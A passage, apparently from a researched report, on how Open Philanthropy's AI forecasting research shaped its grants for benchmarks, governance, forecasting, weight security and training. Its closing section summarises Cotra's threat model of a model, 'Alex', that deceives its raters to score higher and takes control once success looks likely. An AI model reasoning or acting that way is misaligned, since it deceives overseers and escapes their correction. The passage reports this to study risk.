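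A shortage of staff limited spending both before and after the cut. *Our Progress in 2023* reports that grants against catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each person handled more than three times as much money. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement*, written before the cut, says the team expected most of the projects it wanted to fund to meet the bar and was hiring so it could spend more. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recruited heavily for this work, but its grants in the area hardly grew. Berger thought the organisation had hired too slowly.

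There is little evidence that timelines affected these decisions. Cotra shortened her median timeline by about ten years in 2022, which on its own was a reason to spend faster and accept weaker projects. A few months later, Open Philanthropy instead raised its bar for funding. Her shorter timeline may have kept the bar from rising further, but Karnofsky did not give that as a reason.

Timelines may also have been a weaker consideration than the growth of the field. Berger estimated that the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. If the value of an extra dollar rises with the supply of good projects, waiting a year could gain far more than the roughly 3% at risk under Cotra's 2022 timeline. A funder could still have good reason to spend early, mainly on field-building to keep that growth going.

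Beliefs about AI had a clearer effect on how Open Philanthropy divided its money. In late 2022 it began reviewing the balance of its spending between global health and catastrophic risks. It decided to keep the higher bar for catastrophic risks but try to double spending on them within a few years, if it could find enough good projects. It also reduced its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year. GiveWell (2023) wrote that the resulting $300 million over three years was less than it had expected a couple of years earlier.

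Berger cited the fall in assets, the loss of the Future Fund and the surge of interest in AI as reasons for this shift. He added that rapid progress in AI had led him to expect more transformative effects from it and to think it more important to avoid bad outcomes. Some of his colleagues had already thought such rapid progress likely and were less surprised. The reports may have helped to convince them.

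## 2022–2024: A timelines researcher takes over technical safety grants

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 and worked there for more than six years before she led a grant. She described the change in an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. Her first-hand account shows how separate research and grantmaking were at Open Philanthropy. Cotra said she had always vaguely thought she should try making grants, since that was what the organisation did, but deeper research projects kept drawing her away.

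After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy needed extra staff to assess emergency applications from people who had lost grants from FTX's foundation or feared having to give the money back. Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She liked some of the work but couldn't look into any project in much depth.

### How staff had chosen technical grants

At the time, nobody was leading Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. Open Philanthropy staff said in a public Q&A in October 2023 that Dewey and a colleague, Catherine Olsson, had left to work on the problem more directly. Others had left too, some for FTX's foundation. Karnofsky had been handling the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones.

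Cotra had stayed away from this programme partly because of how it made decisions. By her account, most technical grants from 2015 to 2022 were based on rules of thumb such as "This person's a cool researcher and they care about AI safety." Many recipients were academics who worked on interpretability or making models harder to trick. Cotra thought these were reasonable bets, but nobody had worked out in detail how the research would help. For interpretability, that would have meant explaining what technique the research might produce, how an AI developer would use it, and how that would prevent AI systems from taking control.

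During the same years, Cotra's colleagues were writing reports on when transformative AI might arrive and how it could lead to a catastrophe. If Cotra is right, most technical grants did not depend closely on that work. But she was recalling the decisions of a team she had not been on, and there were exceptions. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda in 2016, and Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for technical proposals named the kinds of research it wanted.

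### The case for understanding the research

Cotra wanted to hold grants to the standard she used for her reports. After months of work on a question such as AI timelines, she could usually answer intelligent critics, whether they were more or less worried than she was. If somebody pointed out that interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted to be able to say more than that a funder should support a range of things.

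She also explained why most of Open Philanthropy did not work this way. Forming a view on each line of research takes many conversations and a lot of writing, which delays grants. Reasonable people will still disagree afterward, so a sensible funder will hedge by spreading money across several approaches and trusting different advisers with parts of it, which it could have done at the start.

Cotra agreed that a funder should hedge, but in her experience the homework still changed the details of decisions in important ways. It let her work with researchers to find the version of an idea that best served her goals, and then propose that they pursue it. She thought it had other benefits, but called them nebulous and said she might not be great at defending them.

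How convincing this is depends on what the study changes. If a funder is going to support ten fields anyway, spending six months to learn that one of them should get slightly more money is probably a waste. The time is much easier to justify if it leads researchers to do better projects. Cotra described this benefit only in general terms and did not compare her results with what a quicker process would have produced.

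She settled on a compromise she called a barbell. For renewals, and for people who approached the team, she mostly followed the old method and decided fairly quickly. She used the rest of her time to develop a programme she could justify in depth, and in late 2023 she chose tests of what AI agents can do as its focus.

### Why forecasters needed better tests

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as browsing the web or running code. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy wrote that experts disagreed sharply about agents. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects in a few sectors before the technology reached fundamental limits.

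Existing benchmarks could not settle this. Most tested how well a chatbot answered self-contained questions. Some tested agents in games, which may have little to do with real work. The more realistic ones used small errands, such as finding the nearest café or cancelling an order, but an agent could do all of these perfectly and still be far from able to do a job. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptical and worried experts had made the same forecasts for two popular benchmarks, so the scores gave neither group a reason to change its mind.

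A little probability shows what a better test could do. The rule for changing one's mind is

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

In an invented example, a sceptic gives a 5% chance to the claim that agents will soon be able to do most professional work, and a worried expert gives it 50%. If both think a high score on a test is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, a high score changes neither estimate. A harder test might be one that agents have a 50% chance of passing next year if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Passing would raise the sceptic's estimate from 5% to about 34%, and failing would lower the worried expert's from 50% to about 34%.

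Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could shift people's views in either direction. It hoped to use them to predict when AI agents might replace people in common professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research, especially on AI itself. That last possibility was central to both Davidson's takeoff model and Cotra's 2022 revision of her timeline. Cotra drafted most of the call, and Davidson contributed ideas and looked into possible grants.

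### What a good benchmark had to do

The team prioritized three properties. The most important was construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case how much agents will soon affect the real world. Tasks from real professions were therefore much more likely to get funding than games.

The hardest tasks also had to be consequential. Open Philanthropy cited a test proposed by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI system has to make a million dollars. It generally wanted at least one task that would take an expert in a well-paid, fairly common profession a few hours or more.

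Finally, scores had to improve gradually as agents got better. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10% to above 50%, which gives little warning. The team suggested giving partial credit and including tasks of widely varying difficulty, though it was unsure how to achieve this in practice.

It was willing to give up other properties that benchmark designers usually value in order to get these. A single task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars to run, and people could grade the results by judgement. Ten or twenty tasks might be enough, compared with 812 in one existing benchmark. It planned grants of roughly $300,000 to $3 million, over six months to two years.

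Cotra also used the application form to influence the designs. She mainly told applicants to make their tasks much harder and more realistic, even if they already thought the tasks were hard enough.

At the same time, she ran a broader call for other evidence about the effects of language models. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* suggested surveys of users, interviews with people deploying agents in companies, and experiments on whether AI makes workers faster. The team was especially interested in conditional forecasts, such as what experts would expect to happen to the economy if agents reached a certain benchmark score. These could help with any benchmark, since nobody knows in advance what a given score means for the world.

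### The risk of helping AI developers

Good tests can also help companies build more capable agents. Before launching the calls, Cotra asked 47 experienced people who worked on AI risk whether the project would do more good than harm. She told them she expected it to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. She thought the benefits outweighed this, because the tests could convince people that timelines were short, if they were, and make possible safety rules that depend on what AI systems can do.

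Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four did not know. The result may be too favourable, because Cotra chose the respondents herself and they answered under their own names to someone with influence over grants in their field. Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the four who did not know, worried that the tests would give people a false sense of security, and he knew of no workable plan for responding if they revealed a danger.

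### What the money paid for

The broader call closed in May 2024 with $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. Cotra later remembered the call's total as $2–3 million. The benchmark call closed in July after awarding $25 million.

Several of the benchmark grants funded tests of hacking by language models. Stanford received $2,937,000 for a project led by Percy Liang (Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). New York University received $2,077,350 (Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*), and Open Philanthropy recommended $800,000 for the University of Illinois.

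Other grants funded tests of research ability. The Center for Open Science received $1.7 million to measure how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific studies, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*. The Algorithmic Research Group received $1,052,500 for tests of whether agents could speed up AI research, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*. Princeton received $863,143 for a similar purpose, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. Arvind Narayanan, who led the Princeton project, is well known for doubting that AI will transform society quickly. That made him a useful grantee, because other sceptics may be more willing to trust a test he designed.

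Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* describes a $547,452 grant for tests of ordinary office work, using tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do online. Of the roughly $10 million in these seven grants, 58% went to tests of hacking, 36% to tests of research and 5% to tests of office work.

In March 2025, Berger reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the new benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. But such tests go out of date quickly. According to Coefficient Giving, staff wrote in a follow-up call in February 2025 that AI systems already scored at or near the maximum on some relevant benchmarks, and that harder ones were urgently needed.

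Cotra has also become less confident in what benchmarks can achieve alone. In the interview with Wiblin, she said she didn't think they would lead anyone to sound the alarm, because each generation of tests is replaced once it becomes too easy for AI systems. She would rather know whether AI companies are making discoveries faster, although that will only become clear late.

### How strong a case of influence this is

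The benchmark programme is the clearest case of a forecasting question shaping Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Two of Open Philanthropy's timeline researchers worked on the call for proposals and justified it by the need for better forecasts. They excluded projects on whether AI systems have good values or reliably refuse harmful requests, which a safety funder would normally want to support. Berger put all technical safety commitments in 2024 at roughly $50 million, and Open Philanthropy later put them at $40 million. On either figure, at least half of the money went to measuring what AI could do.

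It is harder to say what would have happened without the research. After GPT-4, governments and AI companies also wanted to know which models were dangerous, so another grantmaker might well have paid for tests of whether models could help with hacking or biological weapons. It seems less likely that anyone else would have organised a $25 million programme around a disagreement between forecasters. That focus reflects interests Cotra had developed over years of research.

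The research seems to have affected these grants mainly by training the person who made them. The reports' estimates mattered much less. The case for the benchmarks was that experts disagreed and had no good way to find out who was right, so it would have been about as strong whether the median date for transformative AI was 2040 or 2050. In October 2023, Schukraft wrote that Open Philanthropy had no house view on timelines.

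### Karnofsky's departure

Karnofsky stopped managing Cotra around the time she moved into grantmaking. By October 2023 he was still on the staff but no longer managed the AI teams or approved grants. He was working instead on independent projects, including policies under which AI companies commit to stronger safety measures as their models become more capable. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024.

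Cotra had written a long memo arguing that technical grants should be based on a proper understanding of the research. She wanted the leadership to debate it with her and reach a shared view. The remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI than Karnofsky did. They told her they were somewhat sceptical but that she could try it. She tried to build a team around the idea, but found it hard to hire for a vision she had not fully worked out, and thought she might have got through the benchmark grants faster alone.

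Karnofsky's departure also reduced demand for research like Cotra's, because he had been the one pushing to understand timelines, takeoff speeds and threat models in depth. Cotra thought that under different leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside group, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, to do this work instead.

Even under Karnofsky, her research had not been part of a larger plan. She compared him to the head of a university laboratory, who takes a close interest in a researcher's project but doesn't need the result for something else. In 2025 she worked for Oehlsen, who had taken charge of the AI programmes. She had not previously had a manager who needed an answer and was going to act on it.

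This is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's 2021 claim that his team was making very large decisions based on the most important century hypothesis. Both accounts could be true if he was acting on the broad conclusion that AI might transform the world soon, which he already believed in 2016. But Cotra would probably have known if he had been waiting for her numbers before setting a budget.

### Why technical spending was "too slow"

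Cotra was burning out by mid-2024 and took four months off starting in September. Favaloro, who had earlier helped model global health spending, took over the technical grants late that year, after Open Philanthropy had tried and failed to hire a senior outside expert.

In March 2025, Berger wrote that committing roughly $50 million in 2024 had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy was now trying to catch up. He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to see how progress in AI was making technical research more valuable. Researchers can't run experiments on how a model deceives its overseers until a model can deceive them, so work that was mostly speculative in 2018 could be practical by 2024.

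For most of 2023 Cotra was the only person working mainly on technical safety grants, while the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each. She had no time to run an open application process or get to know academics who might join the field. In October 2023 she estimated that with more staff the programme could easily double its giving, which had been about $25 million the year before.

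Hiring was hard partly because people with the right skills usually preferred to do research, and AI companies paid them more. Open Philanthropy raised the advertised salaries for these jobs that autumn. It may also have been too selective. Two of its staff said that without the best few candidates in earlier hiring rounds, their teams would probably have hired nobody or far fewer people. One of them thought the standard had been somewhat too high.

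More staff might not have been enough. Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the programme back, but said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for money. That is an argument for Cotra's approach, since a grantmaker who understands the research can help create projects that don't exist yet. But her approach also worsened the staff shortage because it took so much of her time. She acknowledged that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with less effort on each.

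Berger did not mention timelines among his reasons for the slow spending. Cotra had shortened her own timeline in 2022, and for most of the next two years she was in charge of the grants that change should have affected most. Her shorter timeline may have made her more eager to spend quickly, but she still lacked colleagues to assess the grants and, if Favaloro was right, enough good projects to fund.

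## Governance, forecasting, information security and training grants

Besides technical safety research, Open Philanthropy funded work on AI policy, forecasts by outside groups, computer security and training for people entering the field. The worldview investigations had implications for all four areas, though these took years to lead to much in security.

### AI governance in 2020

AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, set out his priorities in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* in December 2020. He began with an example of what such work can achieve. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a group that reported on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. The findings made a strong impression on two US senators,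 Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

Muehlhauser had no comparable goal for AI. He was unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He was equally unsure whether faster AI development would be good or bad. He called this "sign uncertainty", because even a successful grant could have a negative effect.

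In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. That increase is often enough to push a grant below the funding bar.

A timeline can't remove this kind of uncertainty. If transformative AI is twice as likely as a funder had thought, a grant's benefit and harm are both twice as likely to matter. The grant worth 20 units would then be worth 40, but a grant with the chances of benefit and harm reversed would go from −20 to −40. The reports could therefore make governance look more important without helping Muehlhauser decide which policies to support.

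Muehlhauser had come to favour a few specific goals, such as better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems are reliable, but he had no concrete list because his expectations were still changing so much. He responded partly by funding GovAI, a research group at Oxford, to study how AI might develop and which goals would help. Other grants went to career advice, scholarships, and training for officials at CSET and the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington. Berger and Oehlsen later cited the same uncertainty to explain why Open Philanthropy's early grants went mainly to research, new institutions and training.

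Muehlhauser's argument relies only loosely on timelines. He expected the AI capabilities that concerned him "in the coming decades", which fits almost any of the in-house estimates, and gave no probabilities. He credited Cotra with the wording of his definition of transformative AI, but did not justify his priorities with her forecast, which had come out as a draft that year.

He also listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. By his rough estimates, 22 of them went almost entirely to governance, of which 14 date from 2020 and only one from 2019. Muehlhauser explained that spending varied a lot from year to year, depending on staff time and on which opportunities turned up, so the increase need not reflect a new forecast. The number of grants is also a poor measure of spending, since the one in 2019 was the $55 million grant for CSET.

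### The call for governance proposals

By 2024 the governance team had a more definite idea of what work it wanted to fund. That July, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024) opened the team's first public call for proposals, which covered six subject areas: technical governance (including tests of AI models and security standards for developers), government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international cooperation, law, and "strategic analysis and threat modeling".

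The call put much more emphasis on specific rules than the 2020 priorities had. The team wanted people to work out government policies in enough detail for officials to debate and implement them. For AI companies, it suggested incident reports, outside audits, and commitments to take certain precautions if a model reaches a set level of capability. It also asked applicants to examine these ideas critically. Governments and companies had begun to adopt AI safety measures since 2020, so the change in emphasis may not have come from the in-house reports.

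However, the call is directly linked to that research. Open Philanthropy told applicants that they would probably do better if they knew the outlook behind its AI grants, and it suggested eleven readings. Four were by its own staff: Karnofsky's "most important century" series, Cotra's 2022 threat model, Davidson's report on takeoff and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Open Philanthropy also invited outsiders to work on the same subjects, including timelines, takeoff speeds and threat models, in the area of strategic analysis.

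This is good evidence that the research affected the programme, though perhaps only modestly. The reading list could have shaped which projects people proposed and how they justified them. But this does not show that the team chose the other five subject areas because of the reports, since a funder with no in-house forecasts could easily have picked the same ones.

The only date in the call suggests that Open Philanthropy wasn't following timelines very closely when it wrote it. It wrote that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within the next 15 years. Fifteen years from 2024 is 2039, close to Cotra's 2022 median of about 2040. Coefficient Giving was still using the same figure, and the same six areas, when it closed the call in January 2026. The figure was only an example, but by then Coefficient Giving's leaders were paying more attention to the possibility that transformative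 AI would arrive within a few years.

New grants under the call typically ran for one or two years, at $200,000 to $2 million a year, whereas CSET and the Berkeley centre had each initially received five years of funding. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to see some success before committing more money, though a funder who expects transformative AI soon might well prefer short grants too.

Staff time limited this programme too. By October 2024 the team had received so many strong applications that it raised its standard for considering them. When Coefficient Giving closed the call, it wanted staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves. Open Philanthropy continued to make large governance grants alongside the call. It recommended $2,995,207 for GovAI in February 2025 and granted $5,423,018 to Oxford's AI Governance Initiative around the same time.

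### Paying other people to forecast

The in-house reports left a great deal of uncertainty, some of which better data could reduce. For example, Cotra later corrected her 2020 figure for how much computation a dollar bought, a quantity someone could have measured.

Open Philanthropy was paying outsiders to work on such questions before it had its own research team. It first funded AI Impacts in 2016 and recommended another $364,893 for the group in June 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support*. That same month, it began funding Epoch (now Epoch AI), which collects data on AI trends and uses them to forecast AI development, with a first grant of $1,960,000 (Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*).

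The table follows the list of donations in Epoch AI's *Funders*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
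| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data on AI data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The dates are somewhat uncertain, since Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* puts the $4,132,488 grant in February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported a renewal of Epoch's funding, worth $68 million over three years. The money will help Epoch roughly triple its capacity, expand its work on benchmarks and data, and study the economics of AI. The October payment is about a third of the total, so it was presumably the first instalment. The renewal averages almost $23 million a year, compared with roughly $6 million a year for the earlier grants, which total $25.1 million over a little more than four years.

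The smallest of the 2023 grants, for $188,558, has the most obvious connection to the in-house research. Open Philanthropy recommended it for Epoch's "worldview investigations", the name Open Philanthropy had given its own project. But this grant was less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave Epoch before the renewal. Most of the money was general support, which Epoch could spend on whatever it thought most valuable.

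Open Philanthropy also offered prizes for outside research. In 2023 it held a contest for essays that might change its views on timelines or the risk of catastrophe, and Schukraft reported 135 submissions. Six entries shared $225,000 (Open Philanthropy). A separate $75,000 prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its account of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Berger and Oehlsen later said had strongly challenged their organisation's thinking. Open Philanthropy went on to recommend $10,080,000 in general support for the institute, so it was evidently willing to fund forecasts that made its own AI programme look less urgent.

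Open Philanthropy's in-house research at first continued alongside the outside work it funded. Davidson published his takeoff report in 2023, the year after Epoch's first grant, and Cotra kept working on forecasts and tests of AI capabilities after that.

This changed in 2025, when Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith all left. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he was sad to lose them but saw it as a good sign that people could now do such work elsewhere, such as at Forethought and METR, two research organisations that study advanced AI. But he also felt a growing need for in-house researchers who could turn outside work into a grant strategy. A good theoretical paper on using AI systems for safety research, he wrote, is still a long way from a funding plan. Rebuilding an AI research team was therefore a possible priority for 2026.

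By then, outside groups had taken over much of the forecasting, but outsiders could not easily decide what a forecast meant for a particular budget. Epoch, for example, makes no policy recommendations. Its data can still influence a funder, and Berger cited Epoch's index of AI capabilities and METR's measurements when he explained why he had come to take short timelines more seriously.

In 2024 Open Philanthropy launched a separate forecasting programme, partly because its staff found it useful to predict the results of their own grants. The programme supported forecasting methods, tournaments and tools, and later offered $8–10 million for AI models that could help people forecast or reason well. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the programme down and would fund fewer of these AI projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March, but Coefficient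 Giving still makes important forecasting grants through its other funds.

Coefficient Giving remained interested in forecasts about AI after the closure. The $68 million for Epoch came six months later and was about seven times the most it had planned to spend on that last call. It seems to have narrowed its interest to evidence about AI itself, which would also fit with greater concern about short timelines.

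### Protecting model weights

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. Under Cotra's 2020 assumptions, the largest training run in 2035 would cost $32 billion. She thought a transformative model might have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. At two bytes each, these would take up 600 terabytes, or 25 hard drives of 24 terabytes each.

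The theft of model weights matters for most threat models that involve misuse. A company can train its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, monitor its customers, and block those who look dangerous, but someone who steals the weights can avoid the monitoring and retrain the model to stop refusing. In March 2025, Berger noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently said their models were approaching the point where they could help someone design biological weapons.

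Theft also adds to the competitive pressure on companies in Cotra's threat model. A developer a year ahead of its rivals could spend some of that year on safety, but it would lose its lead and much of that time if a rival stole its model. A short takeoff makes this worse because good security takes a long time to build, so a company might have to start before its models looked worth stealing.

Berger wrote in the same review that Open Philanthropy's work on AI information security had lacked "a clear internal owner in recent years", even though the organisation had recognised its importance early on. He thought it had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff. By then it had made a number of grants in the area and planned to do more.

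His account is strong evidence that analysis alone did not produce a programme, though it doesn't rule out occasional earlier grants, and he didn't say exactly when staff had recognised the problem. The grants for tests of hacking by language models do little to change this conclusion, because those tests measure how well AI can attack computer systems, whereas the information security work tries to stop people from stealing AI.

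The delay may be partly because security did not clearly belong to any existing team. The 2024 governance call listed cybersecurity for model weights under technical governance. A year later, Berger and Oehlsen grouped information security with technical safety methods. Both teams were already short of staff. Cotra, by contrast, had both the idea for the benchmarks and the authority to fund it.

Berger treated the delay as a mistake in hiring. A funder could also have reasoned that philanthropy was less necessary because AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to guard their models, but Berger did not offer this as a defence.

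### Training researchers

Timelines should matter more for training than for almost anything else a funder supports, because students contribute little until they finish. The table compares six months of training with a five-year doctorate, assuming the student then works on AI safety until transformative AI arrives.

| Transformative AI arrives after | Years of work after six months' training | Years of work after a doctorate |
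|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 19.5 | 15 |
| 10 years | 9.5 | 5 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 0 |

When the date moves from 20 years away to 10, the short programme loses about half its value and the doctorate loses two thirds. The loss is larger if graduates go on to train others. A group of researchers that doubles every five years is 16 times its original size after 20 years, but four times after 10. Shorter timelines are therefore a reason to prefer short courses and people who already have most of the skills. They become a reason to stop training people only when the date is very close.

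MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, fits this description quite well. In his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger dated the first grant, of $250,000, to 2019, when what became MATS was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The earliest grants under the MATS name came later, including $195,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2021 for a two-month programme, so Berger was probably counting a grant to a forerunner.

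The funding then grew quickly. Starting in April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,008,127 in grants for the second cohort. The third cohort received $2,047,268 in November, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*. Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments that month, so staff had either approved the grant just before the pause or thought it good enough to be an exception.

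Open Philanthropy funded the fourth cohort through two nonprofits, giving $428,942 to one (Open Philanthropy) and $1,240,840 to the other (Longterm Wiki's *Grant*). This brought the total for the first four cohorts to about $4.9 million. More grants followed, including $2,321,550 for research during the winter of 2024–25 (Open Philanthropy). The $2,321,550 may include the $660,000 listed for the same purpose in Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*.

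MATS started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 it ran several cohorts a year, with about 100 scholars in each, and reported that more than 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. Because MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, some of these alumni would probably have entered the field anyway. Berger used MATS as his main example of an early grant whose benefits had compounded. He also disclosed that his wife had joined its staff in December 2025.

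There is some evidence that shorter timelines affected training grants. MATS's funding rose about tenfold between November 2021 and November 2022, and during that year Cotra published her shorter timeline, which she expected to affect mainly recruiting. But the $1 million for the second cohort came before she published it, and a promising young programme would probably have grown anyway. Stronger evidence comes from 2022, when Bergal and Zabel cited potentially short timelines while discussing how to judge funding for student groups.

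Any change in the mix of grants is harder to see. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that AI safety had to build new fields "on a deadline", and they listed career advice for people who wanted to enter the field quickly. The following year Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious safety projects. It thought many people already working at leading AI companies could have more impact by founding such projects. These people need much less training than students, so this is the kind of change one would expect from a funder with shorter timelines.

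Coefficient Giving does not seem to have cut funding for newcomers to pay for it, though. MATS kept growing, and Zabel, who had once helped run the funding for student groups, now led a separate team planning for transformative AI within the next few years. The other AI teams still spread their grants across different possible timelines, so a programme that would take a decade to produce results could still be worth funding if there was a reasonable chance that transformative AI was at least that far away.

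### How visible the influence was

In the table, "documented" means the funder's description of the grants refers to the in-house research or the questions behind it. "Plausible" means beliefs about timelines probably affected the grants, but those beliefs may not have come from the reports.

| Area | Influence of the reports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance grants up to 2020 | None found | Muehlhauser focused on transformative AI but justified his choices by uncertainty about which policies would help. He attributed changes in spending to staff time and available opportunities. |
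| Governance call, 2024–2026 | Documented | Open Philanthropy recommended four staff works to applicants and invited research on timelines, takeoff and threat models. |
| Forecasts about AI | Documented | Open Philanthropy funded Epoch's "worldview investigations" and gave prizes for essays that could change its views on timelines and risk. |
| General forecasting methods | None found | The programme aimed to improve important decisions in many fields, and Coefficient Giving closed it in 2026. |
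| Information security | None found | Staff recognised the problem early, but Berger wrote that nobody clearly owned the work. |
| Training and field-building | Plausible | Bergal and Zabel cited short timelines in 2022, and Cotra expected her revision to affect recruiting. MATS's growth has other possible explanations. |

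## 2021 and 2025: The threat models behind the technical calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2025 calls for technical AI safety proposals grew out of the same worry. Developers train AI systems partly on ratings from people, who make mistakes, so a system can sometimes earn a better rating by misleading its raters than by doing what they wanted. A capable enough system might learn goals nobody intended and hide them until it has the power to pursue them.

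This threat model suggests at least two things a grantmaker could fund: better ratings and ways to inspect what a model is pursuing. It doesn't show how likely either is to work.

### Cotra's argument for a takeover

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. (Karnofsky retold the argument for general readers in the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*) Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at their computers. Finally it practises a huge variety of tasks, from writing software to giving business advice, and training strengthens whatever earns it high scores, many of which come from people. Cotra called this "human feedback on diverse tasks". She thought it was the most straightforward way to build transformative AI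 because it combines methods that companies were already using.

Cotra argued that AI systems are more likely than not to take control if three assumptions hold. First, companies keep building more powerful models and don't stop before the models could defeat humanity. Second, the training method keeps working until models can do science on their own. Third, companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She examined this scenario to show what extra safety work had to achieve, without claiming that companies would really be so careless.

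The argument has five steps, beginning with training that appears to make Alex both useful and safe. When Alex says something deceptive, researchers penalise it and add similar cases to the training. Cotra expected this to remove nearly all the bad behaviour that people could recognise and test for.

Training also makes Alex a good planner. The tasks are too varied to solve with memorised tricks, and Magma wants creative plans because they are valuable in research.

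Alex then comes to understand its own situation. It reads about machine learning, writes training software and deals constantly with the people who rate it. Cotra compared Alex to a junior lawyer who knows that drinks after work affect who makes partner, and she thought Alex would probably understand its own incentives better than the lawyer understands theirs.

The fourth step is the most important. Whenever the raters are wrong and Alex knows it, Alex scores higher by agreeing with them. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would score higher by keeping quiet. She called this strategy "playing the training game".

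Better ratings might not solve the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose that Alex does 1,000 tasks, earns a point each time the raters approve, and can spot 20 tasks on which they are mistaken. Complete honesty earns 980 points, while telling the raters what they want to hear earns 1,000. If Magma hires better raters and cuts the mistakes to five, honesty earns 995 points, still less than 1,000. Honesty never scores higher, and it ties only if Alex can't find any mistakes.

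In the last step, Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research, including work on better chips and better AI. Progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In the laboratory, Alex could gain only a little by deceiving people, but now it could take control of the scores. If it earns 90% of the maximum score while people are in charge, 100% after a successful takeover and nothing after a failed one, a takeover has the higher expected score once its chance of success passes 90%. A weak system would never get near that threshold and would go on behaving well, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of what a stronger version might do.

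Cotra thought the result would be much the same if Alex ended up with goals other than a high score, because it could pursue most goals more easily without people interfering. Punishing a failed attempt might only teach it to wait for a better opportunity.

### The objection that training may produce honest models

Some researchers told Cotra that training might favour honesty even where honesty scores slightly lower. Telling the truth may be simpler than keeping track of both the truth and a false story. Early lessons may also last. A child who learns not to steal, at an age when adults easily notice theft, usually grows into an adult who doesn't look for chances to steal. Training could settle on an honest strategy and stay there, because it doesn't search every possible strategy for the one with the highest score.

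Cotra replied that this was dangerous to rely on, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce an automated scientist yet fail to find a strategy that reliably scored higher. She accepted that training may fall short in many strange ways, but saw no reason to expect it to do so in exactly the way that would suit us.

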